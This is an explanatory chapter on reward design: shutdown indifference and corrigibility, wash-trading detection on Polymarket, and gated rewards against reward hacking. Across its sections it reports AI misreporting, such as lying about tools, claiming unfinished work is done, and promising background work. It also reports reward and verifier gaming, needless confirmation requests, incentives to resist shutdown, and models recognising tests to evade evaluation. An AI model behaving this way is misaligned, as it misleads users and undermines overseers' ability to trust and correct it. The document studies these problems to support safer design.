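In 2010, the researcher Stuart Armstrong proposed using compensation to deliberately make an agent indifferent to being shut down or changed. An agent that expects to achieve more if it keeps running has a reason to stop people from pressing its off switch. The designer can remove that reason by adding just enough utility after a shutdown to make up the difference. Unlike Forethought's payments, this compensation is a number in the agent's utility function rather than money.

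If N is the agent's expected utility when nobody presses the button and S is its expected utility when somebody does, the compensation is N − S. The agent expects

S + (N − S) = N

after a shutdown, the same as if it had kept running. It therefore has no reason to guard the button or to press it.

The problem arises when the agent can bet on whether someone will press the button. *An Impossibility Proof Relevant to the Shutdown Problem and Corrigibility* describes a bet that creates one paperclip if nobody presses the button and destroys a million if somebody does. (Corrigibility is an agent's willingness to let people correct it or switch it off.) The table shows the bet for an agent that values each paperclip at 1 and expects to make 100 if it keeps running and none if it is shut down.

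| | Button not pressed | Button pressed, before compensation | Compensation | Button pressed, total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No bet | 100 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Bet | 101 | −1,000,000 | 1,000,101 | 101 |

Whether or not anybody presses the button, the agent gains 1 by betting. The probability of a shutdown therefore doesn't affect its choice, and it takes the bet even if it is 99% sure of losing. The compensation acts as free, unlimited insurance for the agent's utility, but it doesn't replace the million paperclips. By the same arithmetic, the agent would refuse a bet that destroyed one paperclip if the agent kept running and created a million if it was shut down.

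An obvious repair is to fix the compensation at 100 and never recalculate it. The agent would then reject the million-paperclip bet unless a shutdown was extremely unlikely. But it would still accept a reasonable bet, such as one that wins 10 if nobody presses the button and loses 5 if somebody does, when both are equally likely. It would then have a reason to prevent anyone from pressing the button, because it would expect 110 if it keeps running and only 95 if it is shut down.

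### Why indifference rules out sensible betting

*An Impossibility Proof* shows that no other repair can fully satisfy both aims. It begins with two conditions:

- **Sensible betting.** If two actions leave the probability of the event the same, the agent prefers the one with the higher average payoff.
- **Indifference.** If one action pays more than another when the event happens, and also pays more when it doesn't, the agent prefers that action, even if the other makes a favourable result more likely.

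In the proof's example, Northland and Southland are at war, and the agent can send a courier to either country with a bet on the winner. The courier is a persuasive pacifist, so whichever country the courier visits has only a 10% chance of winning. The courier also charges 0.1 to carry a bet against the country visited.

| Action | Payoff if Northland wins | Payoff if Southland wins | Chance that Northland wins | Average payoff |
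|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visit Northland, bet on Northland | 1.0 | 0.0 | 10% | 0.1 |
| Visit Northland, bet on Southland | −0.1 | 0.9 | 10% | 0.8 |
| Visit Southland, bet on Southland | 0.0 | 1.0 | 90% | 0.1 |
| Visit Southland, bet on Northland | 0.9 | −0.1 | 90% | 0.8 |

If the courier visits Northland, sensible betting favours a bet on Southland, which will probably win. Visiting Southland with the same bet avoids the fee and pays 0.1 more whoever wins, so indifference favours the third row over the second. Southland is now likely to lose, so sensible betting favours the fourth row over the third. Indifference then favours the first row over the fourth, because the first row also avoids the fee.

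The agent preferred every change it made, but it has returned to the action it started with. Somebody could charge it a small amount for each change and then repeat the cycle. The proof extends this example to any utility function that doesn't rate all outcomes equally, so a designer has to give up at least one of the conditions in some situations.

Sensible betting may be the better condition to weaken. A reader who commented on the proof imagined an AI that could improve human intelligence either through careful trials or by releasing a virus that also made people never want to switch the AI off. Both actions could leave almost no chance of a shutdown, and the virus would bring results sooner. The condition would then favour the virus, because it depends only on how likely a shutdown is, not on how the AI made a shutdown unlikely.

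Forethought's proposal gives up indifference instead. The developer doesn't recalculate the system's pay after each bet, so the system has to consider the odds. But a system that earns a wage has some reason to avoid being shut down, because it would lose its future pay unless the developer kept paying it.

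## How to detect that the stake has been cancelled

Someone who runs a bonus scheme can look for cancelled stakes with three checks:

1. Work out the agent's total payoff if the tracked outcome is good, then if it is bad, adding up all linked accounts and contracts. If the two totals are nearly equal, the agent's net exposure is close to zero.
2. Take away the side payment and ask whether the activity would still pay.
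3. Compare the growth in side payments with a measure of the outcome that earns nobody a reward.

### Flat payoffs, with and without the bonus

Suppose that a programme pays every participant a bonus of 5, and that good and bad outcomes are equally likely.

| Participant | Good outcome, before bonus | Bad outcome, before bonus | Difference | Average before bonus | Average with bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
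| A | +40 | −35 | 75 | +2.5 | 7.5 |
| B | −1 | −1 | 0 | −1 | 4 |
| C | +1 | +1 | 0 | +1 | 6 |

A has a real stake and loses 30 in a bad outcome even after the bonus. B and C have no stake, but only B is unprofitable without the bonus. Houlian Chen's round trips in the PJM market had the same pattern as B, losing money until the refund was added.

The designer needs both results, because a negative average before the bonus doesn't by itself show that the stake has been cancelled. Many honest participants would lose money without a bonus, which is often why the designer offers one. For example, someone who stands to gain 30 or lose 35 has a negative average before the bonus but still cares a great deal about the outcome.

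C may be a market maker, a trader who offers to buy and sell at the same time so that others can trade without waiting. A programme meant to create a busy market needs traders like C. If C buys 100 shares at 49 cents, sells them at 51 cents and has costs of $1, it makes $1 whatever the shares are worth later.

A subsidised market maker can have the same payoffs as B. In a quiet market, C might wait longer for customers, so that its costs rise to $3 and it loses $1 before the bonus. The bonus then keeps a useful trader in the market. An observer can distinguish C from B by looking at their trading partners. A market maker trades with strangers who wanted to buy or sell, while B may be trading with another account of its own.

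Adding up the gains and losses of linked accounts can show that they nearly cancel out. In May 2025 an account called Mazric on the prediction market Polymarket bought 33,970 shares that would pay $1 each if one side won a baseball game, and an account called Therzia took the opposite side. Mazric made about $14,900 and Therzia lost the same amount. *Network-Based Detection of Wash Trading* (Sirolly, Ma and colleagues, 2026), a Columbia University study first released in November 2025, places both in a group of 514 accounts that trade almost entirely with each other. The average account in the group had gained or lost $17,134, but the whole group was only $1,347 ahead after $109 million of trading.

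Testing only two outcomes may also miss the problem. With the executive's collar described earlier, a designer who compares the payoffs at share prices of $100 and $120 would see nothing wrong, but the payoffs at $60 and $80 are identical.

For a learning system, the designer can rescore recorded runs without the progress bonus. In the three-state example, the agent that circles forever then scores zero.

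### Measures that nobody is paid to improve

When side payments grow much faster than the result they are supposed to support, some participants may be collecting them without a stake in that result. A designer can compare the two growth rates using only totals, without knowing who holds which contracts.

On Polymarket, a useful measure is open interest, the value of all the shares people hold in undecided markets. Someone who sells $1,000 of shares back and forth between two accounts a hundred times creates $100,000 of trading volume but adds nothing to open interest.

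By early January 2025, more than half of the accounts that had ever traded on Polymarket had made their first trade after the US presidential election two months earlier. Open interest had not risen to match, according to the original 2025 version of the paper by Sirolly, Ma and colleagues. Among markets with at least a million shares traded, those with high volume relative to open interest also tended to have more suspected wash trading. A high ratio isn't proof of wash trading, because honest traders who use fast computer programs also raise it.

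Traders can also produce high volume cheaply. Polymarket's market on whether Nicolae Ciucă would win Romania's 2024 presidential election was its fifth largest by number of shares, with 326.5 million traded. Most of those shares cost a fraction of a cent, and all the trading came to only $2.6 million. Sirolly and colleagues classify 98.5% of it as likely wash trading.

Developers can use the same check on AI systems. Cursor saw Composer's editing rate fall and realized that it was asking too many questions. The navigation agents that kept leaving their goal earned more and more reward while their success rate collapsed.

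*Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes how OpenAI used language models to search past ChatGPT conversations for users who became more upset, and then to try to work out whether ChatGPT had caused it. ChatGPT was about twice as likely to break OpenAI's rules for its models in these conversations as in others. In one, ChatGPT ended almost every message with the same offer to continue, eight times in a row, instead of taking the obvious next step. In another, it promised to work in the background, which it couldn't do, and the user waited for hours.

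OpenAI does not use this measure of mood as a training target. If it did, a model might learn to keep users cheerful while doing none of the work, and the measure would become less useful for finding such cases. Moods also worsen for reasons unrelated to the model, so a bad mood doesn't prove the model was at fault, but it is a reason to read the conversation.

### Finding accounts that trade with each other

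Polymarket did not verify identities during the period studied, so users could easily hide that several accounts were theirs. It also charged no trading fees, and many users hoped that it would reward active traders with a digital token. But Polymarket records its trades on a public blockchain, where anyone can see which accounts, or wallets, traded with each other. Sirolly and colleagues analysed every trade from November 2022 to October 2025, a total of 29 billion shares worth $15.5 billion.

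Their method gives each wallet a score from 0 to 1. The initial score is the proportion of a wallet's volume that comes from markets where it closed its position at least once. A position counts as closed if it has shrunk by at least 99.5% from its peak. The program then updates every wallet's score:

new score = ½ × (initial score + average score of trading partners)

Partners count in proportion to how much the wallet trades with them. The program repeats this step until the scores stop changing, which took 12 rounds.

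Take two wallets that always close their positions and trade only with each other. Both start at 1 and stay there, since ½ × (1 + 1) = 1. A market maker also starts at 1 if it always closes its positions. Suppose that its customers trade only with it and keep the shares they buy, so that they start at 0. The market maker's score settles at 2/3 and the customers' scores at 1/3:

- market maker: ½ × (1 + 1/3) = 2/3
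- customers: ½ × (0 + 2/3) = 1/3

The program flags a trade only if both wallets score above a cut-off. For each market, it picks the cut-off between 0.8 and 0.99 at which the suspected wallets trade least with everyone else. If outsiders are involved in more than 10% of the suspected wallets' trading at every cut-off, the program flags nothing in that market. The market maker in the example scores below 0.8, the lowest possible cut-off.

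The program flagged about 24% of all shares ever traded on Polymarket. The weekly figure peaked at nearly 60% in December 2024, stayed below 5% for most of the summer of 2025 and rose to about 20% in early October. Over the whole period, the program flagged 45% of shares traded in sports markets but only 3% in cryptocurrency markets. Fewer than one market in ten had any flagged trades. These percentages count shares rather than dollars, so the cheapest shares have a large influence.

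### How reliable the wash-trading estimate is

Nobody has a list of confirmed wash trades on Polymarket, so Sirolly and colleagues tested the method indirectly. Their strongest evidence comes from payments between wallets, which the scoring program doesn't use. They traced the money of a group of 1,028 wallets to one wallet that had sent about $5,000 to each of six others. The group traded $407 million, almost all of it on sports, and lost $511 in total. The program flagged 99.9% of the trades within the group.

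The timing of the flagged trades also suggests that the program doesn't often mistake honest trading for wash trading. With a fixed cut-off of 0.8 or more, it flagged almost nothing before June 2024. If it often made that mistake, it should have flagged some trades in those months too.

To test what the program misses, Sirolly and colleagues wrote separate searches for simple patterns and checked how much of the volume they found the program had also flagged. It flagged 95% of the volume in clusters of wallets that passed similar amounts around, and 64% of the volume from pairs that opened and closed positions with each other within three minutes. It flagged only 12% of the volume in three-way trades. Most of these trades came from a group that sometimes failed to complete the triangle, which left some wallets with open positions and low scores.

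An older method, published by Victor and Weintraud in 2021, searches for sets of trades that leave every trader holding what they held at the start. It found 26.5% of the volume that the newer program flagged, while the newer program found 80.5% of the volume that the older one flagged. The newer program flags more volume, but this comparison can't show how many of the extra trades were honest. The groups of linked wallets can't show that either, because Sirolly and colleagues chose them for looking suspicious.

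Better evidence is occasionally available. Aloosh and Li (2024), in *Direct Evidence of Bitcoin Wash Trading*, used leaked internal records from a bitcoin exchange to identify traders who had filled their own orders. They used these known cases to test indirect detection methods. Several proved useful, including one that checks whether trade sizes begin with each digit about as often as numbers in real data normally do.

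The 10% rule can also miss a lot of wash trading. The program flagged nothing in Polymarket's three biggest markets, two on who would win the 2024 US presidential election and one on Donald Trump's inauguration. The research firm Chaos Labs had concluded that about a third of the volume in the presidential market was probably wash trading. Genuine and fake trades may be too mixed in such busy markets for the program to separate.

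A trader can also produce empty volume without a partner. In one market, 3,866 small wallets bought shares at 99.6 cents and sold them at 99.5 cents, with 12 apparently genuine market makers on the other side. Each round trip lost a tenth of a cent per share, which could be worth paying for a future reward. The program generally doesn't flag such trades, which resemble B paying C a small fee for help collecting the bonus.

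### Mapping possible hedges before a programme starts

A designer can look for likely hedges before paying anybody by drawing an influence diagram, a map of a decision that shows choices as rectangles, uncertain events as ovals and payoffs as diamonds, with arrows for what affects what. In the diagram for the oil driller mentioned earlier, an arrow runs from the oil price to profit, and the price of airline shares is connected only to the oil price.

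Bhattacharjya and Marinescu represent a hedge as an extra payoff attached to one of the uncertain events. They calculate the value of a perfect hedge, which is how much better off a cautious agent would be with the best side bet on that event that pays zero on average. For a driller who has decided to drill, a perfect hedge is worth $7.68 million on the amount of oil, $3.26 million on the oil price and $1.61 million on airline shares.

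The same calculation works for participant A. Suppose A is as cautious as the AI system in Forethought's example, with the utility function 1 − e^(−0.01w). Before the bonus, taking part is worth as much to A as a certain payment of

−100 × ln(0.5e^(−0.4) + 0.5e^(0.35)) ≈ −4.4

A perfect hedge pays A 37.5 after a bad outcome and costs A 37.5 after a good one, leaving A with 2.5 either way before the bonus. With the bonus of 5, joining is worth 7.5 to A with the hedge but only 0.6 without it. The hedge is therefore worth about 6.9 to A, so the designer should expect A to look for one.

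Bhattacharjya and Marinescu developed the method to help agents find hedges, but a designer could use it to anticipate them. The designer would draw a typical participant's diagram, rank the events by the value of a perfect hedge, and check which ones participants can bet on. The event with the highest value isn't always the greatest concern, because participants may have no way to bet on it. Few people would insure the amount of oil under one particular site, whereas anyone can trade airline shares.

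The ranking depends on how cautious the participants are, which the designer may not know. In an example about a manufacturer's supply chain, a perfect hedge against natural disasters was worth six days of delay to a very cautious company, but about eight hours to a company with ten times the tolerance for risk. The value is always zero for a risk-neutral agent, so a designer could not use the calculation to detect a risk-neutral trader making round trips for a refund. The designer could still detect the problem from the diagram. If arrows run to the bonus from trading volume but not from the outcome, the bonus will survive a cancelled stake.

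The simplest version of the calculation also assumes that the agent's choices stay the same after the hedge, so it can't show a manager who stops working. In another of the paper's examples, an automated machine-learning system has committed to two tasks and is considering a third. Taking on the third task reduces the value of the system's position by 39% if it must keep its current setting, but increases the value by 42% if it can switch. Bhattacharjya and Marinescu leave the general problem of recalculating the agent's choices for future work.

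### Testing a model on past conversations

For language models, developers can look for bad habits before release by simulating how people will use the model. OpenAI's method, as Williams and colleagues describe it, has five steps:

1. Take a random sample of recent conversations with the current model, and cut each one off after a message from the user.
2. Have the new model write the next reply.
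3. Use an automated audit to search the replies for new kinds of misbehaviour.
4. Count how often each known kind appears, and use that as a forecast.
5. After release, measure real conversations in the same way and compare.

Williams and colleagues applied this audit to about 1.3 million conversations from four GPT-5 models, spanning August 2025 to March 2026. It would have caught calculator hacking before the release of GPT-5.1, which is encouraging. However, they ran the audit afterwards, and calculator hacking was the only new misbehaviour they knew of in ChatGPT during the period. It was also fairly common, which made it easier to find.

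The forecasts for GPT-5.4 varied in quality. The table gives cases per 100,000 replies for four behaviours in which a model avoids work or misrepresents it.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |
| Needless requests for confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Claiming unfinished work is complete | 256.0 | 281.2 | 259.1 |

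Williams and colleagues predicted that the rate of calculator hacking would fall steeply, but it tripled. Their forecast was 21 times too low, the largest error of all. They attribute most of their large errors to differences between the simulation and the real product, since they used a different system to generate the replies. They estimate that with a perfect copy of the real system, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold.

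Across all the forecasts, the median error was much smaller, at 1.5-fold according to OpenAI. The method was best at predicting large changes. Among types of prohibited content whose rate changed by at least half, it got the direction right in 12 of 13 cases, compared with 7 of 13 for OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts. But on average the simulation was no more accurate than assuming that GPT-5.4 would behave like GPT-5.2, and it was less accurate for 9 of the 20 behaviours.

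Tools are the hardest part to simulate, because a search or a command may give a different result on another day. For coding agents, Williams and colleagues had a second model simulate the tools' responses, using a copy of the original code and records of earlier responses. When another model was asked to pick the real run from a pair, it chose the simulated one 49.5% of the time, up from 11.6% without the code and records.

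The simulation can't measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. It also produces only one reply per conversation, so a model that keeps asking questions to put off a difficult task might look reasonable, because its first question often is reasonable. Outside researchers can try the method on public conversations, but in OpenAI's tests the average error was 2.4-fold with those conversations, compared with 1.75-fold with its own recent data.

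### Hidden contracts and agents that adapt

Private contracts, such as any swaps that the hedge fund Aurelius held on Windstream's debt, are the main obstacle to calculating an agent's total payoff. Comparing side payments with outcomes can still show that a programme as a whole has a problem, but not which participant is responsible.

Accounts can also be hard to link. One group on Polymarket moved its money along 81 parallel chains of wallets. Of its 12,036 wallets, 1,823 traded, usually for less than a day each, and the rest only passed the money on. The program flagged 56% of the trading within the group. Money that passes through a large crypto exchange is even harder to follow, because the public record doesn't show who sent it.

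Traders who learn how a detector works can change their behaviour to avoid it. One Polymarket trader always kept at least 3,000 shares while selling and buying back about 12,000, and did this 280 times in a few hours, using three new wallets each time. The detector did not flag these trades because the position never closed. Sirolly and colleagues therefore can't tell whether flagged trading fell in the summer of 2025 because Polymarket cracked down or because traders changed their methods.

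Language models can behave differently if they recognise a test. When researchers asked GPT-5.2 to sort conversations, it labelled 99% to 100% of those from traditional tests as tests, but only 5.1% of the simulated ones and 5.4% of the real ones. A model at GPT-5.2's level of ability is therefore unlikely to notice that it is in a simulation of this kind.

Newer models are more alert to testing. The AI news site Transformer reports that GPT-6 Astra mentioned being evaluated much more often than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The safety lab Apollo Research concluded that low rates of misbehaviour in its tests of Astra "do not provide substantial evidence" about whether the model is aligned. Futurum Group's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra* reports that OpenAI also simulated Astra's work on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks and found about half as many serious warnings as for Sol. That result is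 harder to dismiss because the tasks were realistic. But detecting deception often depends on a model's written reasoning, and Astra writes down less of it than earlier models did, so some of the fall in warnings could come from misbehaviour that left no written trace.

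## Reward designs that resist decoupling

A designer who can't detect every hedge can still choose payment rules that make hedging less profitable. Each rule below works only under certain conditions and has drawbacks, and determined agents can get around it.

### Pay on net exposure

The most direct rule is to scale the bonus to the stake that the agent has kept. If the agent starts with a stake of s and sells h of it, the designer pays

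B × (s − h)/s

If the bonus is proportional to the stake an agent keeps, an agent that sells half its stake loses half its bonus. The minimum-risk tests in tax law are a cruder version of this design, because they let an investor hedge down to a threshold without losing any of the tax benefit.

A market can apply the rule by netting opposite trades. Suppose it pays $1 per MWh, and a trader buys 1,000 MWh on a route and sells 900 MWh back. The trader would receive $1,900 if the market paid on total volume, but $100 if it paid on net volume.

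The rule works if the designer can see every position held by the agent, the agent's relatives and linked companies. It also denies the bonus to useful traders who end the day with no net position, such as market makers, so a scheme meant to attract them needs a different test.

An agent can get around netting by holding the offsetting position in another market, or by choosing one that is similar but not identical. Houlian Chen's trades in February 2010 paired routes ending at two places whose prices usually moved together. A program that netted only identical routes would not have netted these trades.

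### Keep the bonus below the cost of a round trip

If a round trip costs more than the bonus it earns, nobody will make one for the bonus alone. The designer can lower the bonus or charge a fee.

The bonus has to stay below the cost of a round trip at every moment, not just on average. Suppose a round trip costs $1.10, and the bonus is 50 cents in half of all hours and $1.50 in the rest. The average bonus is only $1, but a trader who trades only in the $1.50 hours makes 40 cents each time.

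A low bonus may also fail to attract honest participants. If they need $2 to join and a round trip costs $1, no single bonus will both attract them and deter empty trades. The designer also may not know the cheapest way to make an empty trade. Suyun Gu allegedly profited from exchange rebates by finding brokers that didn't pass on the fee that normally offsets the rebate.

### Cap the bonus for each verified agent

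A cap limits how much one agent can take, but only if it is hard to pose as several agents. Suppose the cap is $50, the necessary round trips cost $10 and a false identity costs $15. Each false identity then yields a profit of $25, and a thousand yield $25,000. Identity checks make false identities more expensive, but they also deter some honest people, and the cap restricts large legitimate users, such as the laundromats that bought dollar coins.

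Caps are easier to enforce in a training program, which can count every bonus it gives. In *ELLA*, Mirchandani, Karamcheti and Sadigh (2021) trained agents to follow instructions in a grid world, such as putting a ball next to a box. An agent earned a bonus for a relevant smaller task, such as going to the ball, but only once per episode, so it could not earn the same bonus again by repeating the task.

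One design keeps the bonuses small enough that an agent can't get more reward by collecting all of them and failing than by succeeding. If the reward for success is 10 and there are 20 possible bonuses, each must be below 0.5. With a discount factor of 0.99 and success at step 20, the limit falls to about 0.41.

The reward scheme subtracted an agent's bonuses at the end if it succeeded, so success was worth the same whichever route the agent took. An agent that failed kept its bonuses, which gave it some guidance before its first success. Agents learned faster with this scheme in most of the six environments, but they gained little with the most varied instructions and nothing where the smaller tasks were almost as hard as the full one.

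A safe bonus can be too small to help. In one environment, success at the last permitted step earned a reward of 2 and there were 36 smaller tasks, so the most cautious limit was about 0.056 per bonus before discounting. A designer who knows how quickly a good agent finishes can set a higher limit. The limit also depends on a good agent being able to succeed reliably. With 20 bonuses of 0.4, collecting them all earns 8, while an attempt with a 50% chance of earning 10 has an expected reward of only 5 if it leaves no time to collect bonuses.

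### Release the bonus only with the outcome

A gated bonus pays nothing unless the agent succeeds. Suppose that success pays 10 and each of up to 20 steps pays 1.

| What the agent does | Added bonus | Gated bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Takes 20 steps and fails | 20 | 0 |
| Takes 5 steps and succeeds | 15 | 15 |
| Takes 20 steps and succeeds | 30 | 30 |

With the added bonus, an agent earns more from a slow failure than from a quick success, whereas with the gated bonus it earns nothing if it fails. Gating also strengthens the incentive to succeed, because the bonus then depends on success. For an agent that takes all 20 steps, increasing the chance of success from 50% to 60% raises its expected reward by 1 with the added bonus and by 3 with the gated one.

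The gate doesn't stop an agent from adding unnecessary steps to a successful run, since 20 steps still earn more reward than 5. A designer can avoid this by gating a reward for good work instead of a reward for each step.

### Added and gated rewards in practice

*Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training: What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026) describes a switch from adding reward terms together to gating them. Verma trained a 4-billion-parameter model to answer questions by searching Wikipedia. The reward combined a score for the answer, points for basing it on the retrieved text, and penalties for excessive, repeated or malformed searches.

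By step 1,000 the training score was about 0.50, but the share of exactly correct answers on separate test questions had fallen from 26.8% to 19.9%. Training collapsed at step 1,302. Verma doubled the maximum response length in case responses were being cut off, but training collapsed again.

Verma then changed the formula. Let F be the overlap between the words in the model's answer and those in the correct one, from 0 to 1. The new reward was

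F + g(F) × (the other rewards and penalties), where g(F) = F/(1 + e^(−F))

The gate g is 0 for a completely wrong answer, 0.31 when F is 0.5, and 0.73 for a correct answer. Verma reports that this gate stopped the hacking. Removing the other rewards altogether did not work, because a model rewarded only for F made many needless searches and also collapsed.

This formula also exempts wrong answers from the penalties, so a model that predicts it will fail can search without limit. Elsewhere in the book, Verma recommends applying penalties for unsafe actions, invalid requests and loops whether or not the agent succeeds.

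Two controlled comparisons also favour gating. Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *ReCode*, trained a coding model with 7 billion parameters and had a second model score its reasoning. They compared three ways of using that score over the first 500 training steps:

- adding it to the reward every time
- multiplying it by the share of tests the program passed
- adding it only if the program passed every test

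The model did best with the strict gate and worst when the score always counted. Without a gate, the reasoning score rose nearly to its maximum within 50 steps while the model's coding stopped improving. In the full training run, the gated score raised the average across several coding benchmarks to 58.5%, from 54.9% when the model was rewarded only for format and passing tests. One reason may be that a gated score can still distinguish between correct programs.

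Tu, Li and Wen (2026), in *H²R*, found the same order with maths problems. Their model solved 21 of 46 (45.65%) with a strict gate, 19 (41.30%) with a partial gate and 18 (39.13%) with none. With so few problems, the comparison would be weak evidence on its own. A stronger result is that without a gate, 34.2% of the wrong answers received high scores for reasoning.

Small differences between training runs can easily be due to chance. Verma calculates that, with the variation in the book's experiments, confirming a gain of five percentage points would take about 16 runs of each version, and a gain of two points about 99.

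A strict gate also suits pass/fail outcomes, such as whether a program passes its tests, better than a reward model's score for a conversation, which varies continuously and has no obvious threshold. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) describes an experiment with such a score, in which a length penalty applied only above a chosen threshold. All the thresholds tested did worse than multiplying the whole reward by a factor based on length, and the model's answers became too short.

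Verma's smooth gate is a compromise that still gives a partly correct answer some reward. This is a better argument for the gate than Verma's claim that it keeps the reward differentiable, since the training methods in question don't differentiate the reward.

### When success is rare

A learner that nearly always fails a strict gate gets almost nothing to learn from. Many training methods have a model attempt the same problem several times, then reinforce the attempts that scored above the group's average. If every attempt scores zero, the scores don't show which was closest.

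*Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) points out a weakness of any reward that arrives only at the end: it can't distinguish between attempts when none of them succeeds. If the model makes eight attempts at each problem, each with a 1% chance of success, about 92% of the groups of eight contain no success. With a 0.1% chance, more than 99% contain none. An added bonus would at least distinguish between the attempts, although it might reinforce the wrong ones.

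The coding results fit this explanation. In one test, the gated reasoning score raised the success rate of Fan and colleagues' model from 58.5% to 68.3% on easy problems but left it at 9.7% on hard ones. On another set of hard problems, where the model already succeeded more often, the rate rose from 29.7% to 33.8%.

Verma suggests training on worked examples first, starting with easier tasks, or giving partial credit. Partial credit is safest when it depends on verified progress. For an agent filling in a web form, that means checking whether the fields contain the right values, not whether the agent clicked on them.

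*Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) gives an example of partial credit for a maths problem whose answer is 117. The correct answer earns 1, and 118, a known near miss, earns 0.6. Any other answer earns a score for its reasoning. Because models often repeat early steps to collect partial credit, the formula deducts 0.3 for repeating steps without reaching the answer. The deduction depends on the scorer detecting the repetition, and few designers could work out the near misses for thousands of problems.

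Another option is to leave a small part of the reward outside the gate. *StructReward* (2026) gives 0.10 for correct formatting regardless of the answer. A correct answer adds 0.25, and good intermediate steps can add up to about 0.86, but only if the final answer is right. A wrong answer therefore earns at most 0.10. The formatting reward helps an agent early in training learn to present its answers, but it doesn't help the agent get them right.

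### How agents get past a gate

A gate is only as reliable as the check that opens it. In an experiment in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), a model had to replace every digit in a sequence, but the automatic check covered only the last pair. Each problem included a hint with the right last pair and a wrong beginning, so copying the hint earned as much as solving the problem. Occasional audits of the whole answer can distinguish copying from solving.

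The designer also has to choose the right event to check. *CodeDance* (2025) describes a bonus for every successful use of a programming tool. The model learned to submit code that contained only comments, which ran without errors and did nothing.

People and firms may also be able to get around this design by selling the gated bonus along with the rest of the stake.

### Pay on results that outsiders can't trade or insure

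Paying managers for results that are hard to insure can preserve their financial stake in those results, even where a ban on hedging would be hard to enforce. A bank will readily offer a contract on a listed company's share price, but few outsiders would insure a manager against missing a target for safe repairs, because they would have to check the repairs and worry that the manager would stop trying.

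The difficulty of checking the result is also the main drawback, because the designer has to check it too. If the measure is poor, the designer may stop the hedging but pay for the wrong thing. Agents can still insure each other by secretly pooling their bonuses.

### Defer part of the payment

Deferring payment gives the designer time to see the outcome and find offsetting trades. If PJM had held each refund for 90 days, it would not yet have paid any for Chen's June trades when its market monitor called him on 2 August. PJM would still have needed a rule that let it keep the money.

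Agents usually want more money if they have to wait for it. Suppose an agent discounts future pay at 10% a year and the designer can borrow at 4%. To replace $100 today with a payment in three years, the designer has to promise about $133, which costs the designer about $118 in today's money. The agent also has to trust that the designer will still be willing and able to pay.

The agent may again cancel its stake by selling the future payment, as executives do with prepaid forwards. If the agent instead takes an ordinary loan, which it must repay whatever the outcome, its stake remains intact.

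### The price of putting risk on the agent

Gating and deferral make an agent's pay less certain, and a risk-averse agent must be paid to accept this. The extra amount is the risk premium, which is approximately

½ × r × variance of the pay

where r measures the agent's dislike of risk. Suppose a designer replaces a certain bonus of $10,000 with a 50% chance of $20,000. The average is the same, but the standard deviation is now $10,000, so the variance is 100 million. If r is 0.00003, the risk premium is about $1,500, and the agent values the new bonus at only $8,500. Doubling every amount would quadruple the premium to $6,000.

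For this reason, economists don't recommend putting all the risk on the agent. In the earlier model of executive pay, an executive with a stake of b makes an effort of b/c. After subtracting the cost of that effort and the risk premium, the company and the executive together gain

b/c − b²/(2c) − ½rb²σ²

The joint gain is highest when b = 1/(1 + rcσ²), which is two-thirds in the earlier example. A full stake (b = 1) would produce 50% more effort but reduce the joint gain by a quarter.

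A risk-neutral learning system needs no risk premium. The cost of gating its reward is the lost learning signal.

### Why no imperfect reward is completely safe

Skalse and colleagues proved that when an agent may choose its actions at random, a pair of rewards is safe from hacking only if one reward is the same for every policy or both rank all policies in the same order.

Their cleaning robot shows why randomness matters. The owner cares equally about three rooms but rewards the robot only for the attic and the bedroom. If the robot either always cleans a room or never does, this reward is safe, because a higher reward never means fewer clean rooms. Now let the robot clean some rooms only part of the time:

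| Policy | Reward paid | Rooms cleaned on average |
|---|---|---|
| Always clean the attic only | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Always clean the kitchen, and the bedroom 90% of the time | 0.9 | 1.9 |

The robot gets more reward for the policy that is worse for the owner. An expected reward is an average weighted by the probability of each outcome, so if two reward functions give outcomes different relative values, some change in those probabilities will raise one expected reward and lower the other.

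A gated bonus can also pay more to an agent that succeeds less often. With the numbers used earlier, an agent that succeeds 90% of the time after 5 steps earns 13.5 on average, while one that succeeds half the time after 20 steps earns 15.

The theorem doesn't apply if the designer restricts the agent to a finite list of policies, such as fixed procedures without randomness. Skalse and colleagues proved that there is then always a safe reward that isn't just a copy of the true one. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects a condition in that result, requiring that the policies' patterns of visits to states and actions don't all lie on one line. This excludes the case of only two policies, where any reward that distinguishes them either agrees completely with the true reward or reverses it.

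Even then, the theorem doesn't guarantee that the designer's chosen reward is one of the safe ones. Merely excluding bad policies doesn't help either. The impossibility result still holds if the agent is limited to near-optimal or nearly deterministic policies, because small adjustments remain possible.

Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that the definition is very strict. A reward counts as hackable if it ranks just one pair of policies in the wrong order, even if training would never lead from one to the other. A hackable reward may therefore work well in practice, especially if something limits how far the agent can move from behaviour the designer trusts.

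### Keep the system near a trusted policy

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, start with a reference policy, such as ordinary human driving. The proxy reward should correlate with the true reward in the situations this policy produces. They define reward hacking as what happens when a system trained on the proxy reward does worse by the true reward than the reference policy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) notes that this definition is less strict than that of Skalse and colleagues.

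In one simulation, a few self-driving cars shared a road with human drivers. Average speed is a sensible measure when everyone drives normally. But the cars trained to maximise it blocked the slip roads so that motorway traffic could go faster, which left other drivers stuck.

The remedy is to subtract a penalty for behaving differently from the reference policy. Let ρ be the correlation between the two rewards, measured under that policy. Laidlaw and colleagues proved that

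true gain ≥ (1/ρ) × [measured gain − √((1 − ρ²) × χ²)]

with each gain counted in standard deviations of its reward under the reference policy. The term χ² measures how differently the two policies distribute their time among situations and actions. It grows very quickly when the new policy favours things that the reference policy rarely does.

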